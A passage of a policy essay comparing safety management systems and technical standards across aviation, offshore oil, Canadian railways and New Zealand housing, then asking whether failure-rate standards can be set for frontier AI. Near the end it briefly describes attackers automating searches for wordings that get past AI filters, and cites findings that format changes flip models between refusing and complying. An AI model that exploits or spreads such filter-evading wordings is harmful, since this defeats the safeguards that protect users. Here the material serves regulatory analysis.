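Charter operators have more accidents, so they are easier to study, but results from small groups are still unreliable. From 2015 to 2019, about 1,850 operators had 215 accidents. When the FAA wrote its 2024 rule, 40 charter operators had fully implemented an SMS under its voluntary programme. On average, a group of 40 would have about 4.7 accidents in five years, or 2.3 if an SMS halved their risk. But even without an SMS, the group would have two or fewer about 16% of the time, so a low accident count among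 the volunteers could easily be due to chance.

The rule will extend to all charter operators in 2027, which should provide a better test. If they fly as much as before, a one-fifth reduction would lower their accidents over five years from 215 to 172. That drop is about twice the difference that chance would typically produce between two five-year periods. Researchers would still have to rule out other causes.

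Researchers can also count smaller incidents, which happen far more often, but the American study of injury rates suggests that they may learn little about disasters this way.

### The comparison nobody has made

Every company in these studies also had some baseline of safety rules, including the factories and oil platforms, which had their own technical and workplace safety rules. Thomas explains that governments generally managed safety through prescriptive rules before they began to require management systems. Those rules varied in strictness across countries and industries, but none of the 37 studies compared how well an SMS works under strict and loose rules.

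The results therefore measure only what an SMS adds to other regulation, so they can't be applied directly to frontier AI developers. Without that regulation, an SMS might prevent more accidents, because nobody would have dealt with the simplest hazards yet, or fewer, because managers would have no certified repair station to look for and no standard procedure to check their crews against.

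## Case histories from Boeing, offshore oil, Canadian railways and New Zealand housing

There is no direct comparison of an SMS with and without a baseline layer, so the nearest substitute is the record of individual industries, much of it compiled by official investigators. Boeing had a strong baseline layer and later an SMS, but serious defects got past both. After a disaster in 1988, Britain's offshore oil industry dropped many of its prescriptive rules but gained a regulator that could refuse permission to operate. Canada required its railways to run safety management systems but seldom audited them. New Zealand's house builders had no SMS, but their performance-based rules failed in a way that is relevant wherever a government lets firms choose how to meet its requirements.

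### How MCAS passed certification

The Boeing 737 MAX, which the FAA certified in March 2017, has larger engines than earlier 737s. At high angles of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air), the engines and their housings tended to pitch the nose up. Boeing therefore added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer on the tail. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff, explains that the software relied on only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors.

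A wrong sensor reading could make MCAS push the nose down in normal flight. FAA standards tie the permitted likelihood of a failure to its severity, so Boeing had to rate the severity of this one. Boeing chose "major", which allows a failure to be 10,000 times as likely as a catastrophic one, according to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). That rating also meant that the ban on catastrophic single failures didn't apply. Boeing's engineers let MCAS rely on one sensor because the company's analysis had not rated the system-level risk as catastrophic, according to AINonline's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld MAX Data* (2020).

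The rating depended on Boeing's assumptions that pilots would easily recognise the unwanted movement, could counter it without exceptional skill or strength, would act immediately to relieve the force on the controls, and would follow a memorised procedure if the problem continued. Boeing used the same assumptions for all its models, and they were consistent with FAA requirements and guidance.

Boeing also had pilots assess the hazard in a simulator. The test moved the stabilizer as MCAS would have, but did not simulate the sensor failure that might trigger MCAS. The pilots could see the trim wheel turning and feel the nose drop. They did not have to deal with the other effects of a bad sensor, such as the control column shaking to warn of a stall and alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagree.

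On October 29, 2018, the left sensor on Lion Air flight 610 read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. Over about six minutes, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times. The crew fully countered all but the last few of these movements, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea with 189 people on board. On March 10, 2019, the sensors on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 differed by about 59 degrees. Its crew appear to have cut the electric power to the stabilizer, as the procedure required, but the aircraft was already so far out of balance that they had to keep pulling on the controls. The flight data suggest the power was back on about half a minute before impact. MCAS activated again, and the crash killed all 157 people on board.

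### What the FAA knew

American law lets the FAA authorise a manufacturer's own employees to make certification findings on the agency's behalf. The FAA at first kept some of this work for the 737 MAX, but three years later it had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans to Boeing, and it eventually delegated all 91, according to The Columbian's *Inspector General report details how Boeing played down MCAS*.

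The FAA invited specialists from NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities to examine what had gone wrong. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's certification work was adequate. Some engineers in the FAA office that oversaw Boeing had limited experience of key technical aspects of the aircraft. The team also heard of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA. The review doesn't object to delegation itself, which most aviation authorities use.

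Boeing first designed MCAS for high speeds and later extended it to low ones, and the review describes a "relatively benign" system becoming a much more aggressive one. After a revision in 2016, Boeing had pilots reassess the hazard in a simulator and kept the same rating, but it did not update all the certification documents to match. AINonline reports that FAA flight-test staff knew of the change, but key certification engineers and the people responsible for approving pilot training told the inspector general they did not. Boeing submitted its formal risk assessments of MCAS in November 2016 and January 2017, more than four years into a five-year process. FAA managers said this timing wasn't unusual.

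Boeing also had references to MCAS removed from the flight crew manual, so the FAA board that assesses training needs did not fully understand the system. The Columbian links this to the commercial aim of sparing Southwest Airlines' experienced 737 pilots from simulator training.

*Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, an audit by the Department of Transportation's inspector general, concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process. Even so, the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

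Part of the trouble was that the FAA had approved the MAX as a change to an aircraft it first certified in 1967, so some of the design could meet older standards instead of current ones. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that this procedure worked for separate changes but did not deal adequately with their combined effects. It recommended evaluating how every change affects the whole aircraft, including its crew. This is relevant to AI developers, who often release a new model as an update to an old one.

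Boeing rated the hazard from MCAS too low, using assumptions that the FAA's own guidance supported. If it had rated the hazard as catastrophic, the ban on catastrophic single failures would have ruled out a one-sensor design. An acceptance criterion set by a regulator gives much less protection if the company judges which criterion applies. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure staff argue that if a compliant aircraft can crash twice in five months, the regulations are fundamentally flawed. But at least that ban was sound, and it isn't certain that the aircraft was compliant. The international team found the documents on MCAS so fragmented that it was difficult to tell whether Boeing had fully demonstrated compliance.

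The FAA's first correction also depended on pilots. Nine days after the Lion Air crash, it ordered flight manual changes that told crews how to respond to a runaway stabilizer. It did not order software changes at that point, and it grounded the aircraft only after the second crash. The baseline layer gave the FAA the power to ground every 737 MAX in the United States in November 2018, but the agency still had to recognise that grounding was necessary.

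### Boeing's SMS on paper

Boeing did not have a complete SMS when it designed the 737 MAX, so the crashes are not a fair test of one. In 2009 the company told the FAA that it supported the idea but expected little benefit to its own safety and compliance, and that it preferred voluntary adoption to regulation. In 2015 it promised to implement an SMS as part of a settlement with the FAA, which accepted the system in 2020 as meeting the intent of its rules.

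Congress ordered an expert review after the crashes, and the panel reported in February 2024. The FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes* draws on more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, seven surveys and over 250 interviews. The panel found that Boeing's written procedures reflected the ICAO and FAA frameworks, but that many employees did not know what the SMS was for or how it worked.

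The documents caused some of the confusion. Boeing rewrote its main SMS manual between 2022 and 2023 and described the revision only as "Major Rewrite". Managers counted how many employees had completed SMS training but did not measure what the employees had learned. The company had concentrated on risk management and, to some extent, safety policy, but had not fully implemented the other two SMS components. Employees also thought the SMS should run alongside Boeing's older safety processes without disturbing them, which makes it unclear what the new system was supposed to change.

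Reporting worked poorly too. Boeing introduced a confidential channel called Speak Up in 2019, but employees doubted that it was anonymous and preferred to tell their managers. Reports made to managers did not consistently reach the SMS. In some cases the manager who investigated a complaint could also decide the pay and promotion of the person who made it.

The panel also looked at executives' incentives, where product safety made up about 4% of the annual award for 2022. In August 2023 Boeing changed a sentence in its safety policy from "we make safety our top priority" to "safety is our foundation", although Congress had already ordered a code of ethics that puts safety first. The change in wording probably matters less than the share of the incentive award tied to safety.

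The panel drew these findings largely from interviews and did not investigate any accident, so it could not say how much harm the weaknesses had caused. It also praised some of what it found, including training that became more practical each year and a programme in which employees taught SMS principles to their colleagues. In *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024), the FAA agreed with all 53 of the panel's recommendations. A statement published by the Senate Commerce Committee called for strong safety management systems at both Boeing and the FAA, "not in name – but in reality".

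The panel doubted that the FAA was ready to oversee Boeing's SMS. A regulator that only compared Boeing's manuals with the ICAO framework would have found little wrong. It would have had to interview employees to discover that the system had not reached them.

### Four missing bolts

Seven weeks before the panel reported, a door plug, which fills the opening for an unused exit, came off a new 737 MAX at about 14,800 feet. The pilots of Alaska Airlines flight 1282 landed safely in Portland, Oregon, and eight people had minor injuries. The NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug* (2025) traces the accident to the Boeing factory in Renton, Washington. Workers had opened the plug so that others could repair nearby rivets, and somebody closed it without replacing the four bolts that stopped it from sliding upwards. Over later flights, the plug moved up by fractions of an inch until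 it came free.

The approved design included the bolts, so nobody needed a risk matrix to know that the aircraft was unsafe without them. Boeing's procedures also required workers to create a record whenever they removed an installed part, and that record would have triggered an inspection. Workers didn't create one, so nobody inspected the plug.

Boeing had known for at least ten years that workers struggled with this procedure. It revised the instruction 11 times between 2013 and 2023, often to clarify it, until it was more than 50 pages long and listed more exceptions than cases that required a record. The company sent employees 12 alerts about the procedure from 2020 to 2023, and employees filed 35 Speak Up reports about it between January 2019 and April 2024.

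The FAA also had evidence of problems with the procedure, which came up in 16 compliance cases from 2018 to 2023. Boeing had disclosed nine of these itself. In the year to September 2023, FAA inspectors carried out 76 audits at Renton and recorded 68 alleged violations, none of which specifically mentioned the procedure. Only five inspectors covered 737 production, and the agency normally destroyed records of violations five years after closing a case, which made a ten-year pattern harder to see.

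Boeing's SMS picked up the problem. The company began a formal risk assessment of the removal procedure in June 2023, about three months before the bolts went missing, and was still working on it when the aircraft left the factory. The NTSB called the SMS an immature programme that "lacked formal FAA oversight" and had not identified the risk proactively. None of the production workers investigators interviewed could say what an SMS was. But the FAA's adviser on the system thought Boeing had developed it well, and said the agency had accepted it because the necessary processes and procedures were in place.

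A more mature SMS might have led Boeing to simplify the instruction in time, as the NTSB believes. But Boeing already had ten years of reports and hadn't acted on them effectively, and an SMS that collects more reports doesn't fix that by itself.

The baseline layer worked better after the accident than before it. The next day, the FAA grounded all aircraft of the same model until their operators had inspected the plugs. Within four weeks, operators had inspected nearly all of the 171 affected aircraft and found the bolts in place on every one they inspected. Through an SMS, Boeing could have recommended those inspections, but it had no authority to ground another company's aircraft.

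### Offshore oil after Piper Alpha

On July 6, 1988, an explosion and fires on Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the British part of the North Sea, killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge who led the public inquiry, concluded in 1990 that the day shift had removed a safety valve from a pump for maintenance and that the night shift had started the pump without knowing the valve was missing. The operator, Occidental, had a permit system meant to prevent this kind of mistake, but workers often departed from it. Managers heard of no problems and took that as evidence that the system worked.

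The platform was subject to detailed regulations and needed a certificate of fitness from an approved surveying body. A government inspector had visited in June 1988. Cullen judged the inspections too superficial to be much use as a test of safety. He also thought that many of the regulations imposed particular solutions when they should have set objectives, and that companies could comply without thinking about the hazards of their own platforms.

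The British government accepted all 106 of Lord Cullen's recommendations. Under regulations introduced in 1992, a company may not operate an offshore installation until the regulator has accepted its safety case. In it the company describes the installation and its safety management system, identifies the hazards that could cause a major accident, and shows how it controls them. Later regulations replaced many detailed requirements with goals, such as protecting people from fire and explosion, and ended the old certificates of fitness.

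This is the strongest counterexample to the claim that an SMS needs extensive technical rules beneath it, because a high-hazard industry deliberately removed many of those rules and has continued to operate. However, several things remained beneath the SMS.

One was the regulator's power to reject a safety case. Cullen had responsibility for offshore safety moved from the Department of Energy, which also promoted oil production, to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator. HSE employs specialists who can question a company's engineering and reject the safety case the company has written.

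The law also sets a criterion for acceptable risk. Companies must reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable, which British courts have long taken to mean that they must adopt a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The law may therefore require a fire wall that costs £500,000 even if it would prevent only £300,000 worth of harm on average. HSE has not fixed a single ratio at which a cost becomes grossly disproportionate, so the decision depends largely on judgement. However, it has published limits above which it normally regards a risk as intolerable, including a one in 1,000 risk of death per year for an individual worker.

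HSE limits that judgement by expecting companies to follow recognised good practice as a minimum. Good practice includes industry standards, official codes and the rules of the classification societies that survey ships and platforms. A company may use another method if it can show that it is at least as safe. Offshore engineers had written much of this guidance over decades of designing valves, pressure vessels and steel structures, so Britain could remove detailed rules from the law without losing the knowledge in them.

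The law also requires companies to have independent, competent people verify the equipment that safety depends on, such as fire pumps and emergency shutdown valves. The company chooses these verifiers, but HSE can inspect the arrangement. Some prescriptive rules remained. In 1989, before Cullen had finished his inquiry, the government ordered companies to fit emergency valves to the pipelines that connect to platforms, because burning gas from such pipelines had helped destroy Piper Alpha.

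The offshore regime therefore performs nearly all of the six functions of aviation's baseline layer, though it relies on accepted safety cases and good practice where aviation relies more on detailed standards. It is a counterexample to the view that an SMS must have something like Part 25 beneath it, but it offers little support for letting a company write its own acceptance criterion and approve its own results.

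No British platform has since suffered a disaster on the scale of Piper Alpha, which is encouraging but not conclusive, because one disaster is too few to estimate how often to expect another. Between 2004 and 2007, HSE inspected nearly 100 installations and found widespread weaknesses in the maintenance of safety-critical equipment, years after it had accepted the safety cases. Safety cases can also be treated as mere paperwork. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that those preparing the aircraft's safety case had widely assumed it was safe because it had flown for 30 years.

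### Canadian railways and the train at Lac-Mégantic

Canada has required its federally regulated railways to run an SMS since 2001, on top of the operating rules they already had, many of which the railways draft and the transport minister approves. On July 6, 2013, an unattended train carrying crude oil rolled about seven miles downhill and derailed in the centre of Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. The fire and explosions killed 47 people.

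The train belonged to the Montreal, Maine & Atlantic Railway (MMA). The Transportation Safety Board of Canada (TSB) found that the engineer had parked it on a slope for the night and set seven hand brakes. He tested them while the locomotives' air brakes were also on, so the test did not show whether the hand brakes alone would hold. Later that night a locomotive caught fire and firefighters shut its engine down. Without the engine, the air brakes slowly lost pressure.

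The operating rule was performance-based and required a "sufficient" number of hand brakes. MMA's instructions set a minimum of nine for a train of that length, but the TSB calculated that the train needed at least 17 and possibly 26. Even an engineer who followed the company's minimum would have set far too few, although a proper test should have revealed this.

How many hand brakes a heavy train needs on a particular slope is the kind of question regulators leave to a company's SMS. MMA had written an SMS in 2002, but the TSB found that it was not functioning and that the company had a weak safety culture. Inspectors from Transport Canada, the federal regulator, had repeatedly found problems at MMA, including with how it secured trains. The company usually corrected the problems, but they came back. The regulator did not always check whether MMA had dealt with the causes, and its Quebec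 office did not audit the SMS until 2010.

The Auditor General of Canada, who had begun auditing rail safety before the accident, reported in November 2013 that Transport Canada had completed only about a quarter of its planned SMS audits over three years. A follow-up in 2021, 20 years after the SMS requirement took effect, found that the department was doing more inspections and planning them better. However, the department still could not show that its oversight had made railways safer, and its audits checked whether companies had the required SMS processes but not how well those processes worked.

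After Lac-Mégantic, Canada tightened its baseline technical rules as well as its audits. It restricted where railways could leave trains carrying dangerous goods, and a revised operating rule set minimum numbers of hand brakes based on a train's weight and the slope. This somewhat supports the hope that experience under an SMS can produce technical rules. But the physics of keeping a parked train in place was well known before 2013, and the rule came only after 47 people had died.

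### Leaking houses in New Zealand

New Zealand's leaking houses are a case of performance-based regulation. The Building Act of 1991 and the code that followed it replaced many prescriptive rules with required results. For example, roofs and walls had to keep out water that could cause undue dampness or damage. Neither required builders to run an SMS or anything like one.

Builders could follow a published solution or persuade the local council that an alternative would perform as well. They could also hire a private certifier instead of the council, and certifiers competed for this work. As fashions changed, many new houses had flat roofs, little or no overhang, and smooth plaster-like cladding without a drained cavity behind it. Changes to timber standards in the 1990s also let builders use untreated pine in wall frames. Water that got in could not easily get out, so the frames rotted.

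A government-appointed group led by Don Hunn, a former senior public servant, investigated in 2002 and blamed a failure of the whole system, from designers and builders to inspectors and the national building authority. In 2009 the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers estimated that about 42,000 homes had been affected, at a cost of NZ$11.3 billion.

The rule specified a sensible result, but nobody could observe it when it mattered. An inspector looking at a finished wall couldn't see whether it would leak in five years, and there was too little reliable guidance for judging new combinations of cladding, framing and design. By the time the damage appeared, many of the companies responsible no longer existed. Coglianese and Lazer would expect limits on results to fail in this situation.

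Parliament replaced the law in 2004, but New Zealand kept its performance-based building code. The government abolished the building authority, introduced licences for building practitioners and made councils meet accreditation standards before they could issue permits. Newly published methods of complying with the code required a drained cavity behind many types of cladding, and the government restored requirements for treated timber.

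### Comparing the four

| Case | Acceptance criterion | Regulator's expertise | Feedback from failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing | Precise and external, but Boeing rated the severity of the hazard | Too little knowledge of MCAS, and few inspectors at the factory | Ten years of reports on part removals without an effective remedy |
| UK offshore oil after 1992 | Broad legal test, applied by the regulator with reference to good practice | Specialists who can reject a safety case | Inspections found poor maintenance after acceptance |
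| Canadian railways | "Sufficient" brakes, with a minimum chosen by the company | Few SMS audits, and little assessment of effectiveness | The same defects returned after inspections |
| New Zealand housing | No undue dampness, with weak guidance on how to judge it beforehand | Uneven skills among councils and private certifiers | Leaks stayed hidden for years |

The most precise criterion in the table did not give the best protection. Boeing worked under a limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, while British oil companies work under a phrase that courts and engineers have to interpret. The British regulator can still use that test to stop a platform from operating, because it examines the reasoning behind the company's answer. The FAA had the same power over MCAS but did not understand the system well enough to exercise it. For frontier AI, this suggests that a government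 could begin with a broad criterion if it had people able to challenge a developer's argument, and that a precise limit would achieve little if the developer alone estimated the risk.

It is harder to give a regulator expertise than the power to refuse approval. HSE's specialists could draw on decades of offshore engineering. The FAA had nearly a century of certification experience and still fell behind on one piece of software. An AI regulator would start with less. Money and staff would help, but part of the British regime's strength comes from good practice that engineers had already worked out, which a regulator can't get by hiring.

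Feedback was available in most of these cases before anyone died. On the day before the Lion Air crash, another crew had the same MCAS fault on the same aircraft. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit told them to cut power to the stabilizer, and they landed safely. The captain's maintenance report listed several warnings but did not mention the stabilizer or the switches, so the next crew did not learn what had saved the flight. A good SMS is meant to pass on this kind of information. At Boeing's factory and at MMA, though, information about the problem did reach people with authority, and the problem continued. Those cases support the argument that somebody outside the company must be able to insist on a remedy and must also check whether it worked.

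None of the four cases involved an SMS with no other regulation beneath it. Lac-Mégantic comes closest, because one important rule let the railway, MMA, decide how many handbrakes to set, but MMA was still subject to inspections and to track and equipment standards.

They are also selected cases, since three are known mainly because something went badly wrong and the fourth began with a disaster. Companies with equally weak management and better luck attracted no inquiry. Canada's larger railways operated under the same SMS requirement as MMA without a comparable disaster, so the requirement alone can't explain Lac-Mégantic. New Zealand's choice of performance-based rules can't fully explain its leaking houses either, because British Columbia had a similar epidemic of leaks in its apartment buildings in the 1980s and 1990s under a much more prescriptive code.

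## Whether technical standards can be written for systems that learn

Frontier AI lacks the established good practice that Britain's offshore regulator could rely on. Engineers don't yet know how to show that a large trained model will stay below a fixed failure rate, so nobody can write a frontier AI equivalent of 14 CFR 25.1309. Aviation has faced smaller versions of this problem with ordinary software and, more recently, with neural networks in aircraft. Its experience helps show which standards can't yet be written and which ones a government could adopt now.

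### Why aviation does not rely on testing alone

Suppose a system fails with probability p in each trial and the trials are independent. The chance that it passes n trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below p, a tester needs so many clean trials that a system failing at rate p would have had only a 5% chance of passing them all:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n ≈ 3/p

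About 3,000 trials without a failure are enough to show a failure rate below one in 1,000. At the same ratio, testing against aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours would take about three billion hours, or 340,000 years. A thousand test aircraft flying day and night would need 340 years. If one of them failed and engineers changed the software, they would largely have to start again, because the fix might have introduced a new fault.

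Butler and Finelli made a similar calculation at NASA in 1993, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. If a system has a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, a tester running one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see a single failure. A tester running 10,000 copies would still wait 114 years.

They also examined two shortcuts. One is to fix bugs as they appear, plot how quickly the failure rate falls, and extend the line. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, engineers would reach the target after removing 23 bugs, but rare bugs take so long to appear that finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years.

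The other shortcut is redundancy. If three teams write the same program separately and each version fails on one input in a million, two versions should fail together on about three inputs in a trillion, provided that the failures are independent. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 versions of one program ran on a million inputs, and they failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993) that some inputs are hard to handle, so an input that defeats one programmer's work is more likely to defeat another's. The same problem can arise when AI developers use one model to check another, because two models trained in similar ways may have the same weaknesses.

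Littlewood and Strigini reach the same limit by a different argument. An observer who knows nothing about a program except that it has run for 1,000 hours without failing should give it an even chance of running for another 1,000. For an even chance of a billion hours without failure, the observer needs to have seen a billion already, or to have very strong reasons to trust the program beforehand. A good development method supplies only limited trust. If a method has produced ten successful products out of ten, their formula still leaves a one in 12 chance that the next product will fall short.

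### What DO-178C does instead

Aviation authorities accept evidence about how a company built and checked its software in place of a measured failure rate. The main standard for this, DO-178C, omits guidance on predicting reliability from development statistics because the available methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed", according to a passage quoted in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*.

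Engineers first assign the software one of five levels based on how severe a failure could be, from A for software whose failure could be catastrophic to E for software with no effect on safety. They then write requirements, break these into more detailed requirements, and write code that implements them. Each piece of code must trace back to a requirement, and each requirement must lead to code and tests. Reviewers check every step, with more independence when a failure could be more severe.

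Suppose a requirement calls for a warning when the flaps are up and the aircraft is flying below a certain speed. Testers write tests from this requirement and then measure which parts of the code the tests run, which engineers call structural coverage. At level A, the tests must show that the flap position and the speed can each change the outcome independently. If some code never runs during the tests, a test or a requirement is missing, or the program contains something that nobody asked for. Coverage therefore helps engineers find behaviour they didn't know to test for.

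*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) notes that investigators have attributed no commercial crash to a failure of software certified under the standard, though its source dates from 2011. That record is impressive, but MCAS pushed the nose of the 737 MAX down much as its designers had specified, so checking the code against the requirements could not have fixed the error. Littlewood and Strigini also thought that guidelines of this kind fell far short of the assurance that aviation claimed to need. They believed that even an engineer who had achieved such reliability wouldn't know it until the product had been in use for a very long time.

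An AI regulator could copy DO-178C's idea of judging the development process, but that standard depends on people being able to follow the link between a requirement and the code.

Training breaks that link. An engineer can require a neural network to recognise a runway, but an algorithm then sets thousands or billions of numerical weights from examples, and nobody can point to the weights that implement the requirement. Structural coverage also becomes much less useful, because the code that runs a network mostly repeats the same multiplications and additions. A single image may exercise nearly every line without showing how the network would treat a different image.

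The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (July 2024) states that existing software guidance "is not adequate" for trained systems. Engineers can still apply conventional methods to the software and hardware that run a trained network, but they may be unable to identify all the ways the network could misbehave, which makes the consequences hard to analyse.

Researchers have mathematically proved safety properties of small neural networks, with about 300 neurons, that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. Levy and Perl put the practical limit of such methods at a few thousand neurons. Better tools may raise that limit, but a proof also needs an exact statement of what to prove. Engineers can define a safe distance between two aircraft, while nobody has an equally exact definition of a harmless answer to any question a person might ask.

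### How aviation regulators have treated machine learning

Machine learning in aircraft is an example of how regulators respond when their technical standards don't fit a new technology. They have mostly restricted it to less critical uses while they work on standards, rather than letting companies manage the new risks through their safety management systems.

| Document | Status | What it covers |
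|---|---|---|
| FAA roadmap | Published July 2024 | A plan to begin with less critical uses and settle the evidence project by project |
| EASA's proposed specifications on AI trustworthiness | Proposed November 2025 | Detailed specifications that respond to the EU AI Act |
| EASA concept paper, Issue 03 | Proposed June 2026, with comments until August 12 | Guidance that adds reinforcement learning and advanced automation |
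| SAE and EUROCAE standard ARP6983/ED-324 | Draft, due December 31, 2026 | Networks that don't change in service, for functions up to level C |

The last of these comes from a joint committee of two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, which began work in 2019. The committee first produced SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, a gap analysis explaining why engineers couldn't rely on existing standards for AI. The first full standard has taken much longer. The two bodies' presentation *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) reports about 1,800 comments from one ballot and a target date of June 2026. The committee's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, now gives a target of the end of December.

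Even when finished, the standard will cover only networks that learn from labelled examples (supervised learning) and stop learning before they enter service. It won't apply to functions above level C, the level for failures with "major" effects. It might therefore cover a network that suggests a landing path to a pilot who can see the runway, but not one that lands the aircraft alone in fog, where a failure could be catastrophic. The draft also leaves out information security and human factors.

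The FAA takes a similar approach, separating "learned" AI, which stays fixed in service, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing. A manufacturer can test a fixed network before approval, and must assure each new version before installing it. In 2024, the agency expected methods for assuring systems that keep learning to remain in early research for more than three years. It thought common methods for highly critical fixed networks might be possible in three to five years.

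The FAA expects its existing regulations on aircraft systems to be adequate for fixed neural networks, but applicants have no accepted means of showing that they comply. Meanwhile, the agency wants companies to gain experience with less critical functions, experimental aircraft and small drones. The FAA and the applicant agree on the evidence for each project, and the FAA can record the resulting criteria as special conditions.

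Machine learning is already used in one critical area of aviation, collision avoidance. According to the FAA, the latest standards for collision avoidance systems use risk models developed through machine learning instead of rules engineers wrote for particular scenarios. But collision avoidance is a narrow task with a few measurable inputs, such as the positions and speeds of nearby aircraft, and a short list of possible instructions to the pilot.

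EASA sorts uses of AI by how much people depend on the system. At Level 1 the AI assists a person, at Level 2 it acts under human oversight, and at Level 3 it may operate with little or no human intervention. The agency's examples include guiding landings visually, detecting debris on runways and detecting damage in maintenance photographs. AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reports that the agency is also encouraging "controlled experimentation" in lower-risk areas. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) describes a move towards separate requirements for different areas of aviation.

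EASA leaves more to companies in one case. In a paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific, EASA (2026) explains that an AI tool may not need formal qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies its output. Suppose a maintenance company uses AI to sort photographs of an engine. If an inspector still examines every photograph, the company may be able to manage the tool through its own procedures. But if the inspector examines only those the tool flags, the company is relying on the tool to find damage, so the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk.

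So regulators have let company procedures make up for gaps in technical standards where a reliable check backs up the AI. Neither the FAA's roadmap nor EASA's paper offers an SMS as a substitute for evidence that a critical network works. This is fairly strong evidence of what experienced regulators think, but it doesn't show whether their caution has prevented accidents, because nobody can observe what would have happened under more permissive rules.

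Aviation could also wait, since aircraft fly very safely with conventional software. Waiting may still mean missing some safety benefits, because EASA believes that some uses of AI reduce existing risks or allow safety improvements that conventional methods can't achieve. A similar policy would be much harder on frontier AI developers, because they have no conventional version of their product to sell in the meantime.

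The FAA is learning from individual projects before it writes general guidance, which is roughly what supporters of building standards from experience recommend. But the FAA starts with uses where a failure does limited harm, whereas a frontier developer usually releases the same model for trivial and critical uses at once.

### Why general-purpose models are harder

EASA suggests that authorities ask applicants what task a system is meant to support, what the limits of its use are and what it should not be used for. The maker of a runway camera can answer in a page, and can then collect images that represent the conditions the camera will meet, including rain, glare and darkness. The developer of a frontier model can list forbidden uses, but its customers will ask the model to write software, interpret a contract, plan an experiment and do things nobody has thought of. Without a bounded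 task, a tester can't say what a representative sample of inputs would be.

Littlewood and Strigini warned that this matters even for ordinary software. A program's reliability depends on its environment, and they knew of no way to test it in one environment and predict its failure rate in another. A language model's environment changes whenever a customer connects it to a new database, gives it control of a computer or combines it with other models. The model's weights may be fixed, which would make it "learned" AI in the FAA's terms, yet the system around it can acquire abilities that the developer never tested.

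The number of tests required is less of an obstacle for AI than for aircraft. Butler and Finelli pointed out that a program is much easier to test if it acts rarely in service but can be run quickly in tests. If it acts once a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the million years of testing shrink to 16 days. A developer can likewise run thousands of copies of a model at once, so three billion short test conversations may be feasible.

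But somebody has to decide whether each answer was a failure. People can't read three billion conversations, so the developer would have to use another model to judge them. If that judge misses a class of dangerous answers, the model being tested could get a perfect score and still give those answers. A failure rate per conversation can also mislead. If people held a billion conversations a day with a model, a rate of one in a billion would still mean about one failure a day.

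The formula 3/p doesn't hold for deliberate misuse, because it assumes that the inputs in service resemble a random sample of the inputs in the test. Unlike a storm hitting a wing, an attacker looks for the weakest point. Even if a filter stops all but one in a million harmful requests chosen at random, an attacker can automate the search for a wording that works, use it repeatedly and publish it. The filter then fails nearly every time for everyone who copies that wording.

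Small changes in wording can alter a model's behavior even when nobody is searching for changes that will. Levy and Perl cite work by Gabriel Stanovsky, Perl and others, who found that minor changes of format made leading language models switch between refusing and complying with harmful requests at rates of 5% to 20%. Newer models may be more consistent, but the finding still shows why a regulator shouldn't treat a score on one fixed list of questions as a failure rate.

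### A proposal to certify failure rates

Levy and Perl propose a way to give AI regulation the numerical safety threshold it lacks. A public authority would first set δ, the highest acceptable probability of failure, and ε, the range of input variation within which the system has to behave correctly, such as a certain amount of glare on a camera image. The developer would then have to show that the system's failure rate within that range is no higher than δ.

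The test uses a method called RoMA, which needs no access to the inside of the network:

1. The tester takes an input that the network classifies correctly, such as a picture of a pedestrian, and makes many slightly altered copies.
2. For each copy, the tester records the network's confidence in the most likely wrong answer.
3. A statistical test checks whether these scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. If they don't, the tester applies a mathematical transformation and checks again.
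4. From the fitted curve, the tester calculates how often a random alteration would push the wrong answer's score past a set threshold.

An extension called gRoMA repeats this for many inputs of the same category and averages the results. It then uses Hoeffding's inequality to bound how far the average could be from the true value.

The proposal's strengths include taking the choice of acceptable risk away from the developer and letting anyone repeat the test after an update. In the example of an automatic braking system for cars, Levy and Perl divide the permitted risk among glare, scratches on the lens and electronic noise, weighting each by how often it occurs, and require the total to stay below δ. In this respect their scheme is stricter than 25.1309, which limits each failure condition separately.

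The difficulty is the number they choose. The braking example borrows aviation's one in a billion per hour, which Levy and Perl attribute to decades of expert deliberation, although the FAA's account of Concorde describes a much rougher calculation. They note that Hoeffding's inequality lets a developer work out the necessary sample size in advance. To estimate a rate to within a margin m with 99% confidence, the formula is:

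n = ln(100) ÷ (2m²)

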